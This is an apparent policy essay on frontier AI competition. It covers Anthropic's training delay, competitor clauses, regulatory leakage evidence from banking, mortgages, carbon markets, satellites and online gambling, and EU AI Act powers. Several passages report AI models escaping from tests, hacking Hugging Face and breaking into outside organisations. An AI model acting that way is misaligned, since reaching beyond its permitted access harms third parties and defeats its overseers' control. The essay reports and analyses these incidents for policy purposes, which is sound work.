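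Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applied to training, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a release.

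The appendix does not seem to have required the training delay. Even if a model that Anthropic only expected to build counted as "highly capable", the first commitment required a delay only if there was also clear evidence that no competitor would have such a model soon, but Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second required strong evidence that all such competitors could show they had contained catastrophic risk. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from tests that summer, and in September OpenAI said it was still working towards rigorous safety arguments. The third commitment never requires a delay.

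Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to work on security, monitoring and testing, and to have an outside expert review its findings. The policy did not require it to stop training while it did this work. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A developer with the same policy but less cautious leaders might have kept training.

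### Do competitor clauses lower standards?

Critics fear that every company will use the least careful one as an excuse. In the first game, a developer holds back when it is 60 percent sure that its rival will too. If the rival then drops its promise to pause because it doubts others, and the developer's confidence falls to 40 percent, the developer races, and the rival has helped cause the race it feared.

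Williams and Freund's first reaction to Anthropic's new policy was negative, especially because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They worry that other companies will cite this change as a reason to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They note that a pause would have been a stronger warning than a report in which a company admits high risk but defends releasing the model.

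Companies can also change the thresholds that trigger their promises. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research three times in 2026 before it declared the threshold met. An earlier version set a lower threshold, which a model would meet if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic had committed to explaining how it would make the risks of such a model acceptable. The threshold is hard to define, and the July wording lets the company act on what it expects as well as what it sees. But if a company can redefine a threshold as it gets close, it can also avoid ever reaching it.

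Anthropic's defence is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. When it rewrote the policy, it acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Both games support part of this defence, because a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0 instead of 1.

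Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers suggest how much more ground a company loses by delaying alone. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. The order of American developers wouldn't change if they all delayed by six weeks. Amodei also estimated that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a joint delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that size.

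The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since doing so could force a pause. The November finding fits this argument. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on expectations, when this no longer required it to stop. But it was preparing to sell shares at the time, which gives companies legal reasons to disclose risks, so the policy change may not explain its candour.

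Williams and Freund end up viewing the new policy more favourably than they did at first. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause, and think that using the escape clause instead would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, and value its regular risk reports. But they argue that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

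The evidence so far does not show a general decline. OpenAI tightened its practices six months after Anthropic's change, although an incident of its own was probably the bigger reason. Anthropic kept its existing protections and mainly weakened its promises for the future. A decline would be easiest to see when a company has a burdensome precaution to take, a close rival and no recent scandal, and neither company was in that position in 2026.

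### Whether good practice spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

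In the first game, gaining recruits and customers would reduce what a developer loses by restraining itself alone. If its payoff for doing this is 0.5 instead of 0, it needs to see only a one-third chance that its rival will also restrain itself, instead of one-half. In the second game, a reward of this size doesn't change the developer's choice, because it still gets more by racing, whatever its rival does.

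Some practices have spread between companies. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began with four outside organisations in November. Anthropic's commitment may have had little to do with the pilot, because the White House had meanwhile called for similar steps across the industry.

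These practices are a small burden compared with falling months behind. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether releasing it would start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so one developer's restraint did not prevent the race. Nolan (2026) reports that both companies paused some training in summer 2026, but each did so after incidents involving its own models. These pauses don't show that either company would follow a rival's pause.

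Amodei accepts that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes leading for the sake of influence a poor trade-off. A leading developer encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its precautions, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being first.

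Anthropic's new waiting period suggests how far a company will go alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He gives the example of six generations of models, over which the waits would add up to only 84 days.

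### Joint promises and antitrust law

Developers could avoid waiting for one another to commit first by agreeing on a date. Each might promise to delay its next training run by six weeks from March 1, provided that every other company on a list had published the same promise by February 15. If one refused, the others would not have to delay, so they would lose nothing. This would be enough if no developer could gain by training in secret while the others waited. Otherwise, they would also need inspectors and a penalty.

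At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But customers may see such an agreement as a conspiracy to sell them less. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the companies win, the suit may make their lawyers wary of a promise that names rivals and a common date.

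A government could remove much of this difficulty by requiring the same delay of everyone and checking that they comply. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Such measures could provide the penalty and the inspectors that the second game needs.

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a law can commit to a modest precaution whatever others do, and state exactly how much further it will go if they adopt it too. Anthropic, for example, could keep its 14-day wait and promise to extend it to 60 days once an outside evaluator confirmed that its closest rivals had also adopted a 14-day wait. Its rivals would then know what their restraint would achieve. Because the extension would depend on rivals, Anthropic's lawyers would have to consider the antitrust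 risk. Anthropic would remain committed to the first 14 days even if a competitor were careless.

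## How to estimate departures from the record of other industries

A competitor clause depends on a guess about how much business a careful developer would lose to a careless one. There is little direct evidence of this for AI, but economists have measured how banks, factories and their customers respond to rules they can avoid. If the industry studied resembles AI in the relevant ways, a rule's designer can use these results to make a first estimate of how much activity the rule would drive away.

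### Choosing a comparison

The most useful comparisons are with industries that resemble the AI activity in how easily they can move, whether the rule applies where the product is sold or where the work is done, and how good the substitute is.

AI training is harder to move abroad than a loan but easier to move than a cement works. A cement maker has to build a new kiln abroad and ship a heavy product back, while a bank may only need a different office to sign the contract. Training an AI model requires a large data centre, but a developer that already rents computing power in several countries can choose another of those countries for its next model.

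Evidence from banking suggests that whether activity moves abroad depends on whether a rule is based on location or on market access. In *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) collected more than 1,000 measures that 68 countries had taken to protect their financial systems, and compared them with international banking flows. When a country made its banks hold more capital, local borrowers took more loans from foreign banks. Capital rules are location-based, covering domestic banks and the local subsidiaries of foreign ones, but not foreign banks' branches or loans made from abroad. When a country instead limited the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, they found no increase in foreign borrowing. Such a limit is a market-access rule, since it usually applies to every mortgage sold in the country, whoever sells it.

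The American mortgage market shows how much departures depend on the available substitute. A lender can easily sell a loan below a certain size to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which the government backs. Larger loans are harder to sell, so the lender usually has to keep them, and banks can fund them with customers' deposits. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that lenders without deposits gained 30 percentage points of the market for smaller loans between 2008 and 2017, while banks kept around 80 percent of the market for larger loans. The banks' share jumps by about 30 points exactly at the size limit, even though borrowers just above and just below it are much alike. An average for all mortgages would therefore mislead anyone interested in one kind. The same reasoning favors estimating departures in AI separately for each use of a model,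 because open models are much closer to the best closed ones at some tasks than at others.

Published results also use different measures. Suppose licensed firms supply 90 units of some activity and unlicensed firms supply 10. The government then tightens its rules to reduce the activity, and licensed firms drop to 60 units while unlicensed firms grow to 20. The licensed share has fallen from 90 percent to 75 percent. Leakage is one-third, because the unlicensed firms' extra 10 units cancel a third of the 30-unit cut. A reader can't calculate leakage from the 75 percent figure alone, because unlicensed firms already supplied some of the activity before the rules changed.

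### Bank lending in Britain

The best measurement of leakage comes from British banks between 1998 and 2007. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders stand to lose before its depositors do. The British regulator set each bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its loans and other assets, weighted by risk. The minimums ranged from 8 to 23 percent and averaged about 11. Foreign banks' branches in Britain followed their home countries' rules, which typically required 8 percent.

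Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 branches of foreign banks. To tell cause from effect, they needed changes in the rules that were not a response to lending. The regulator's changes suited this purpose because it based them mostly on how a bank organised its management, systems and reporting, and paid little attention to how fast the bank's lending was growing.

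For each branch, the researchers looked at the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter requirements cut those banks' lending growth by 1 percent, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 percent. But the average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Allowing for the number of each gives

leakage ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 33%

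so branches undid about a third of the cut in lending. Aiyar and colleagues ran six versions of the analysis with different controls, and the same calculation gives between 30 and 36 percent for each of them.

This figure is probably lower than total leakage because it leaves out loans from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. It may also be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that applies to everyone at once. The regulator usually changed one bank's requirement at a time, which put that bank at a disadvantage against other British banks as well as foreign branches. If all the banks had faced the same increase, each might have cut its lending less. Aiyar and colleagues warn against applying their number to other countries or to Britain's future.

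They also report preliminary evidence that foreign banking groups with both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch in Britain appeared to move loans from the subsidiary to the branch. This effect was larger than the shift between unrelated banks. It matters for AI because a company that already operates both where a rule applies and where it doesn't can leave without finding new staff, customers or premises.

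Countries have since closed part of this gap. Under an international agreement called Basel III, one kind of extra capital requirement now depends on where the borrower is, so a German bank lending to a Norwegian company must apply the Norwegian rate. But a company can still get around a higher requirement if its parent borrows in another country and lends it the money. Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues, in *When foreign capital buffers come home*, followed German companies with subsidiaries in countries that raised this requirement between 2014 and 2019, while Germany kept its own at zero. For each percentage point of extra capital, bank lending to a subsidiary fell by about 10.6 percent. The German parent replaced all of the lost lending with its own loans, and borrowed more in Germany to do so. The subsidiary's total debts hardly changed, but the parent's estimated risk of default rose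 by about a quarter.

A market-access rule for AI could have the same weakness. Even if it covered every supplier that sells to companies in a country, a multinational's foreign parent could buy the service and pass the results to its local office.

### Mortgages in the United States

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and regulators tightened the rules for American banks. Mortgage lenders that take no deposits, often called nonbanks or shadow banks, escaped most of the new burden. Their share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. Some of the growth came because online lenders such as Quicken Loans had made borrowing more convenient, not because of regulation.

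Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, separated the two causes in two steps. They first compared counties whose banks were more or less exposed to four new burdens: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of a lenient regulator. For each burden, nonbanks gained more share where local banks were more exposed. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties), they gained an extra 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the burden. The timing also fits, since nonbanks' share jumped in 2011, the year the lenient regulator closed, in the counties most exposed to its closure.

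The county comparisons show that regulation mattered but not how much of the national change it caused. To estimate that share, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose between banks, online nonbanks and traditional nonbanks. They ran it once with the burden on banks held at its 2008 level and once with online lending held fixed instead. Regulation accounted for about 12 of the 20 percentage points that nonbanks gained, or 60 percent. Online technology accounted for about 6 points, and the model left 2 unexplained.

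In the model, regulation accounts for 60 percent of nonbanks' growth, which is not the same as leakage. If nonbanks would have had 38 percent of the market without the new burdens, banks would have had 62 percent instead of 50. By that estimate, the rules moved about a fifth of the mortgages that banks would otherwise have made to nonbanks.

The model's weak point is that it measures the burden of regulation by the business that banks lost to traditional nonbanks, after allowing for interest rates. This assumes that the difference in service between the two stayed the same after 2008, so anything else that turned borrowers away from banks, such as anger over the crisis, would be counted as an effect of regulation. The county comparisons make it unlikely that regulation played no part, but the true share could be well below or above 60 percent.

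Lower prices don't explain the shift, because traditional nonbanks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less interest than banks, and online lenders charged more. In the model, regulation mainly stopped banks from making some loans at all. The 2022 paper attributes more of the move to nonbanks to lawsuits and the risk of enforcement than to higher capital requirements. Someone designing AI rules who counts only the cost of an audit could therefore miss the larger reason developers leave, which may be fear of being sued over what the auditor finds.

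In a simulation by Buchak and colleagues, a higher capital requirement also led banks to sell more of their loans instead of keeping them. The loans they made and kept fell by 88 percent, but their total lending fell by only 25 percent, and mortgage lending overall fell by 10 percent. An official who tracked only the loans banks kept would have greatly overestimated the fall in mortgage lending.

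Nonbanks have continued to grow. They made 65.2 percent of new mortgages in 2024 (Ivey 2025, *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*). Their share of collecting payments on loans guaranteed by federal agencies and the two government-backed companies rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 66 percent in 2024, according to GAO's *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026). Nobody has estimated how much of this later growth came from regulation and how much from technology. But it suggests that a count of departures a year or two after a rule takes effect could miss most of them.

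The government still bears risk from the lenders it left alone. Nonbanks generally have no federal regulator responsible for their soundness, but GAO warns that the failure of a large one could disrupt the mortgage market and cost taxpayers money. The shift does have a benefit, since nonbanks don't fund themselves with insured deposits and their losses therefore don't threaten ordinary savers the way a bank's can.

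### Factories under the EU carbon market

Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and factories to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell allowances, and the EU limits the total. Manufacturers warned that they would lose business to countries with no carbon price.

Researchers have looked for this shift and mostly not found it. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) tested for it in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, using data on the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them. If the carbon price had pushed production abroad, trade should have changed most in the industries that paid most for their emissions. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence of this.

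Because trade data can't show what happens inside a company, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined where multinationals produced their emissions. Like the foreign banks with two British offices, these companies could shift work between existing operations, some of them outside Europe, but they did not move emissions out of Europe in response to the carbon market.

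Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato had reached a similar conclusion in their 2017 review of research on environmental rules and competitiveness. Strict rules had some harmful effects on trade, jobs and the location of factories, especially in energy-intensive industries. But these effects were small compared with those of transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers. Local workers matter to frontier developers too, since many leading AI researchers work in California.

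The absence of leakage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EU gave free allowances to the industries most likely to leave, those with high carbon costs or a lot of foreign competition. By the end of 2009, 60 percent of industrial sectors had qualified, and they produced 95 percent of emissions, according to CE Delft (2021). An oversupply also kept allowances cheap for most of the first decade. The research therefore shows that few factories leave when the carbon price is low and the government shields them from it, but more might leave if they had to pay a high price.

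That test has begun, because the price of allowances has risen sharply since 2018 and the EU gives away fewer of them. Factories last for decades, so a company that finds the new price too high may keep its old plant running and build the next one elsewhere. Ahlvik and Liski's estimates of 2 to 17 percent leakage, which come from a model of how companies would respond, may now be a better guide than the earlier finding of no leakage.

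### American satellites

Until 1999 the US Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial communications satellites. Congress then moved the satellites to the State Department's list of weapons, after an investigation into help that American companies had given to China's rocket programme. The stricter controls also covered American parts, so a European manufacturer that used one controlled American component needed US permission to launch its satellite on a Chinese rocket.

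Manufacturers could avoid this by designing satellites without the American parts. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became Thales Alenia Space, offered satellites advertised as free of them. A Chinese rocket launched one, ChinaSat 6B, in 2007. This kind of exit required no new factory or host country, because foreign companies could already build satellites and only had to find or develop replacements for the controlled parts.

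American companies blamed the controls for the market share they lost after 1999, but the telecoms crash of the early 2000s also cut demand for satellites, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Exchange rates also affected who won orders. Customers order only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share considerably.

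These causes are hard to separate because the new controls applied to every American manufacturer at once. Unlike in the case of British banks, there were no similar companies still under the old rules to compare them with. The satellites built without American parts prove that some buyers and manufacturers avoided the rule, but they don't show how many of America's lost orders had the same cause. Congress later allowed the government to relax the controls, and most commercial communications satellites came off the weapons list in 2014, though the ban on exports to China remained.

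Whether the rule failed depends on what it was for. If Congress wanted to stop American engineers from helping China improve its rockets, a European sale did not defeat the rule. But if the aim was to deny China a modern communications satellite, one willing foreign manufacturer was enough to defeat it. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts make the same point about banks. Higher capital requirements still make a country's own banks safer if borrowers go to foreign banks, but they don't do much to reduce borrowing.

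### Licensed online gambling

Online gambling is unusual because regulators regularly estimate what share of it stays with licensed firms, a figure they call the channelisation rate. Sweden has licensed private gambling sites since 2019 and the Netherlands since 2021. Players in both countries can still reach unlicensed foreign sites, which pay no local tax and may ignore limits on deposits and bonuses.

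In July 2024, Sweden raised its tax on licensed gambling from 18 to 22 percent of what players lose. Its regulator estimated that licensed firms had about 85 percent of the market that year, almost the same as in 2023, so the higher tax had no large immediate effect. But half a year is too short to judge the tax, because companies may pass it on slowly through worse odds or smaller bonuses.

The Dutch figures depend heavily on whether one counts players or money. In the first half of 2025, more than nine in ten players used licensed sites, but those sites received only about half of the money that players lost. This can happen if the few who leave gamble far more than the rest. Suppose 95 players lose €20 each on licensed sites and five lose €380 each elsewhere. Licensed sites then have 95 percent of the players but receive only half of the money lost.

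The Netherlands had tightened its rules shortly before. From October 2024, sites had to check whether players could afford to deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 for those under 24. The tax on licensed gambling rose from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025, and to 37.8 percent a year later. Licensed firms' revenue fell after the deposit rule took effect. A deposit limit is supposed to make people lose less, so the fall doesn't prove that players left, as the industry claims. Only an increase in unlicensed gambling would be leakage, and regulators have to estimate that from surveys and web traffic because unlicensed sites don't report their revenue. The deposit rule and the first tax increase also came within three months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

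### The five cases compared

| Case | Exit route | Measured shift | What made leaving easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bank capital, 1998–2007 | Borrowers turn to foreign branches | Leakage of about 33% | Easy, because branches already lent to the same industries under lighter rules |
| American mortgages, 2008–2015 | Borrowers turn to nonbanks | Regulation explains about 12 of the 20 points nonbanks gained | Easy for loans that lenders could sell, hard for large ones |
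| EU carbon market, first decade | Production moves abroad | None found | Hard, because plants are expensive to move; free allowances also reduced the reason to leave |
| American satellites after 1999 | Manufacturers design out American parts | No reliable estimate | Possible because foreign manufacturers were already capable, but they had to replace parts |
| Swedish online gambling, 2024 | Players use unlicensed sites | About 15% of the market outside | Easy to reach another site, but most players stayed |
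| Dutch online gambling, early 2025 | Players use unlicensed sites | About half of the money outside | Easy, and most attractive to heavy gamblers |

The rows in the third column measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. The gambling figures, for example, include play that was never inside the rules. But the cases suggest that activity shifts most when a capable supplier outside the rule already serves the same customers. In the British and American lending cases, the rule lost part of its effect without any bank having to move. In AI, customers who change supplier may matter more than companies that threaten to move, though public debate concentrates on the companies.

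### Applying the cases to AI

AI training most resembles the factories, because a data centre is expensive and can't move once built. But a steelmaker that moves abroad must ship its steel back, while a developer can send a finished model anywhere at almost no cost. Developers also build new data centres much more often than steelmakers build new mills. The carbon studies are therefore a reasonable guide to whether developers will abandon existing sites, but a poor guide to where they will train later models. A developer with computing in several countries is more like the British groups that shifted loans between their own offices.

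An online AI service is more like a loan or a gambling site, because customers can switch providers without moving. The British estimate of one-third is a sensible starting point for a rule that leaves capable foreign services uncovered. Leakage could be higher for AI because opening an account takes minutes, while getting a business loan takes much longer. It should be lower if the rule applies to everyone who sells in the market and officials can enforce it, as with limits on mortgage size. Even then, the Dutch figures suggest that the few customers who leave may be the ones the rule was most meant to reach.

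None of the cases matches open weights well. An unlicensed gambling site must stay online and accept payments, so a government can ask internet providers to block it or banks to refuse transfers. American nonbanks depend on federal agencies and government-backed companies to guarantee most of their loans, and these guarantors can set conditions. Someone who has downloaded a model no longer depends on its supplier. The satellites built without American parts come closest, because the foreign manufacturer had removed the component that gave Washington control. But they still came from a few known companies that a government could negotiate with.

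Studies of market share measure only how many customers leave. A designer has to estimate separately how much more harm those customers may do if their new supplier has fewer safeguards than the old one ever had.

Because no comparison will be exact, it helps to work out how much leakage a rule could suffer before it stopped being worthwhile. If a rule would prevent 90 units of harm without leakage and its burden on honest companies and users is equivalent to 40 units, the break-even point is

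1 − 40/90 ≈ 56%

At the British leakage rate of one-third, the rule would still prevent 60 units and be worth having, but at two-thirds it would prevent only 30. A designer who finds that leakage in similar industries is well below the break-even point can go ahead without a precise estimate. If the two are close, it is worth gathering better evidence first, perhaps by applying the rule to one use of AI and comparing activity inside and outside the rule's reach before and after it takes effect. The measurements should continue for several years, since the shift in American mortgages took that long.

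### When one outsider is enough

Leakage of one-third leaves two-thirds of a rule's benefit if the harm is additive, but perhaps none if it is weakest-link. Even a small departure rate is then little comfort. Suppose 20 developers can each build a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, and the record of other industries suggests that each has a 5 percent chance of leaving. On average only one will leave, which would hardly affect an additive harm. But if they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is

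1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Four of the five cases provide little help with this, because they involve measuring the volume of lending, emissions or gambling, and a single careless lender or polluting factory does limited damage. The satellite controls are the exception, if their aim was to keep modern satellites out of China. Officials then needed to know whether any foreign company could build a good enough satellite without American parts, how long it would take and whether its government would allow the sale. America's share of world sales was irrelevant to that aim.

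For the most dangerous AI capabilities, rule designers should name each possible supplier and ask whether it will stay. A leakage rate from another industry can help them judge how many ordinary users will switch, but not whether the one supplier that matters will stay.

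## How to make staying worth more and leaving worth less

If a rule would make an essential supplier leave, a government can weaken the rule, raise what the company gains by staying, or lower what it gains by leaving. The second and third options widen the gap between those gains, which is the most the rule can cost the company before it leaves. Rewards for staying also go to companies that would have stayed anyway. Measures against leaving can provoke other governments and push companies to find substitutes.

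### Access to a large market

Under a market-access rule, the reward for complying is being allowed to sell in the market. This reward costs the government little, though customers may pay higher prices or wait longer for products. The threat of exclusion works on any company, foreign or domestic, that earns more in the market than it spends on compliance. It doesn't affect a company that has no interest in selling there.

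A large market can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because companies often apply EU rules worldwide even where no law requires it. Her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which could have kept its own connector outside Europe but put the USB-C socket the EU required on all its iPhones from the iPhone 15 onwards.

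The last condition depends on relative costs. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Europe, and an EU safety requirement would cost $300 million a year if it applied only to a separate European model. Maintaining that second model would cost another $150 million, for a total of $450 million. If meeting the requirement with a single worldwide model costs $400 million, the developer will do that, and people outside Europe will get the safer model too. But if the developer could replace the second model with a regional setting for $50 million, offering two versions would cost $350 million, and only Europeans would benefit. In both cases the developer stays in Europe because it earns far more there than it spends on compliance.

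Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's account to the draft AI Act. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread as companies changed their products worldwide and other governments copied the law. They thought such product changes were most likely for "high-risk" systems sold by large American firms, such as software that screens job applicants. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

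The EU's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models already apply. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of these models, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice. A developer can't easily confine this work to Europe, because once it has secured a model's weights against theft or tested whether the model helps people make weapons, it has done so for every country where it sells that model. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is much easier to limit to one region. We should therefore expect a stronger Brussels effect from requirements on the model than from requirements on the service. But the signatures are weak evidence of such an effect, since several of these companies had safety policies before the Act and must also obey California's law.

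Lancieri and colleagues doubt there will be a Brussels effect for AI, because they expect other governments to insist on their own rules. This objection is strong where rules conflict, for example over what political content a model may produce. It is weaker for safety tests, because a company can test more than American law requires without breaking it.

### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

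The EU plainly failed to meet the condition of enforcement capacity until August 2, 2026, when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The €15 million limit, which applies to companies with turnover up to €500 million, is about fifteen times the fine for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which threatens everything a developer gains by staying. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

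The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The first serious test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open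 that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities, and that its drafters never foresaw models escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which reports both interviews, adds that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

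It is harder to tell whether the EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two exemptions, one for research and testing before a model is on the market or in service, and one for systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo argues that neither exempts internal use in general. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover a coding agent that a developer's engineers use every day, even if nobody outside the company can buy it. But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights,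 and Pistillo considers the question open.

A broad exemption would give developers an easy exit. A developer could keep its most capable model in-house, use it to speed up its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one, losing only the sales of the better model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU could do the same by amending the Act, which would be safer than relying on a court to accept the comparison with a virus.

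### Other rewards for staying

A government that buys AI services can choose to buy only from developers that follow its rule. This helps most when the purchases are a large share of a developer's income, which they often aren't. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for the largest developers. A contract also gives the losing bidders no reason to stay once it has been awarded. Suppose four developers compete for one that would bring the winner $60 million in profit. Each might accept a rule that costs $12 million, since a one-in-four chance of winning is worth $15 million. After the award, the three losers would be paying $12 million for nothing. Regular purchases from every approved supplier would do more to keep developers in than one large contract. The government must also be willing to drop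 a supplier that breaks the rule, which is difficult once government offices depend on the product.

Protection from liability can be worth more than a contract. In American mortgage lending, the threat of lawsuits drove more business from banks than higher capital requirements did. The nuclear industry received such protection in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what companies would have to pay after a reactor accident because investors feared unlimited claims. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published technical details of their models.

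Such protection gives developers less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an average cost of $20 million a year. Capping damages at $400 million lowers this to $8 million, so the developer would accept a rule that costs it up to $12 million more a year. But the cap also reduces what the developer saves by taking a precaution that halves the chance of an accident, from $10 million a year to $4 million. If the precaution costs $6 million a year, the developer will drop it unless the rule requires it. The victims of a large accident also lose compensation. A government should therefore limit liability only for harms that the rule requires good precautions against, and only for companies that took those precautions.

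Replacing many state rules with one national rule saves money without reducing safety, if the national rule is as strict as the strictest state's. Three state audits at $4 million each cost a developer $12 million. If one national audit costs $5 million, the government could require another $7 million of precautions and leave the developer no worse off. A national rule also makes leaving less attractive, because a developer would have to give up the whole country, not just Illinois, to escape the audit. The danger is that Congress overrides the states and replaces their rules with a weaker one. States would also lose the ability to try stricter rules first, as Illinois did with audits. A law that overrides state rules only where the federal duty is at least as strict would keep most of the saving and avoid much of the danger.

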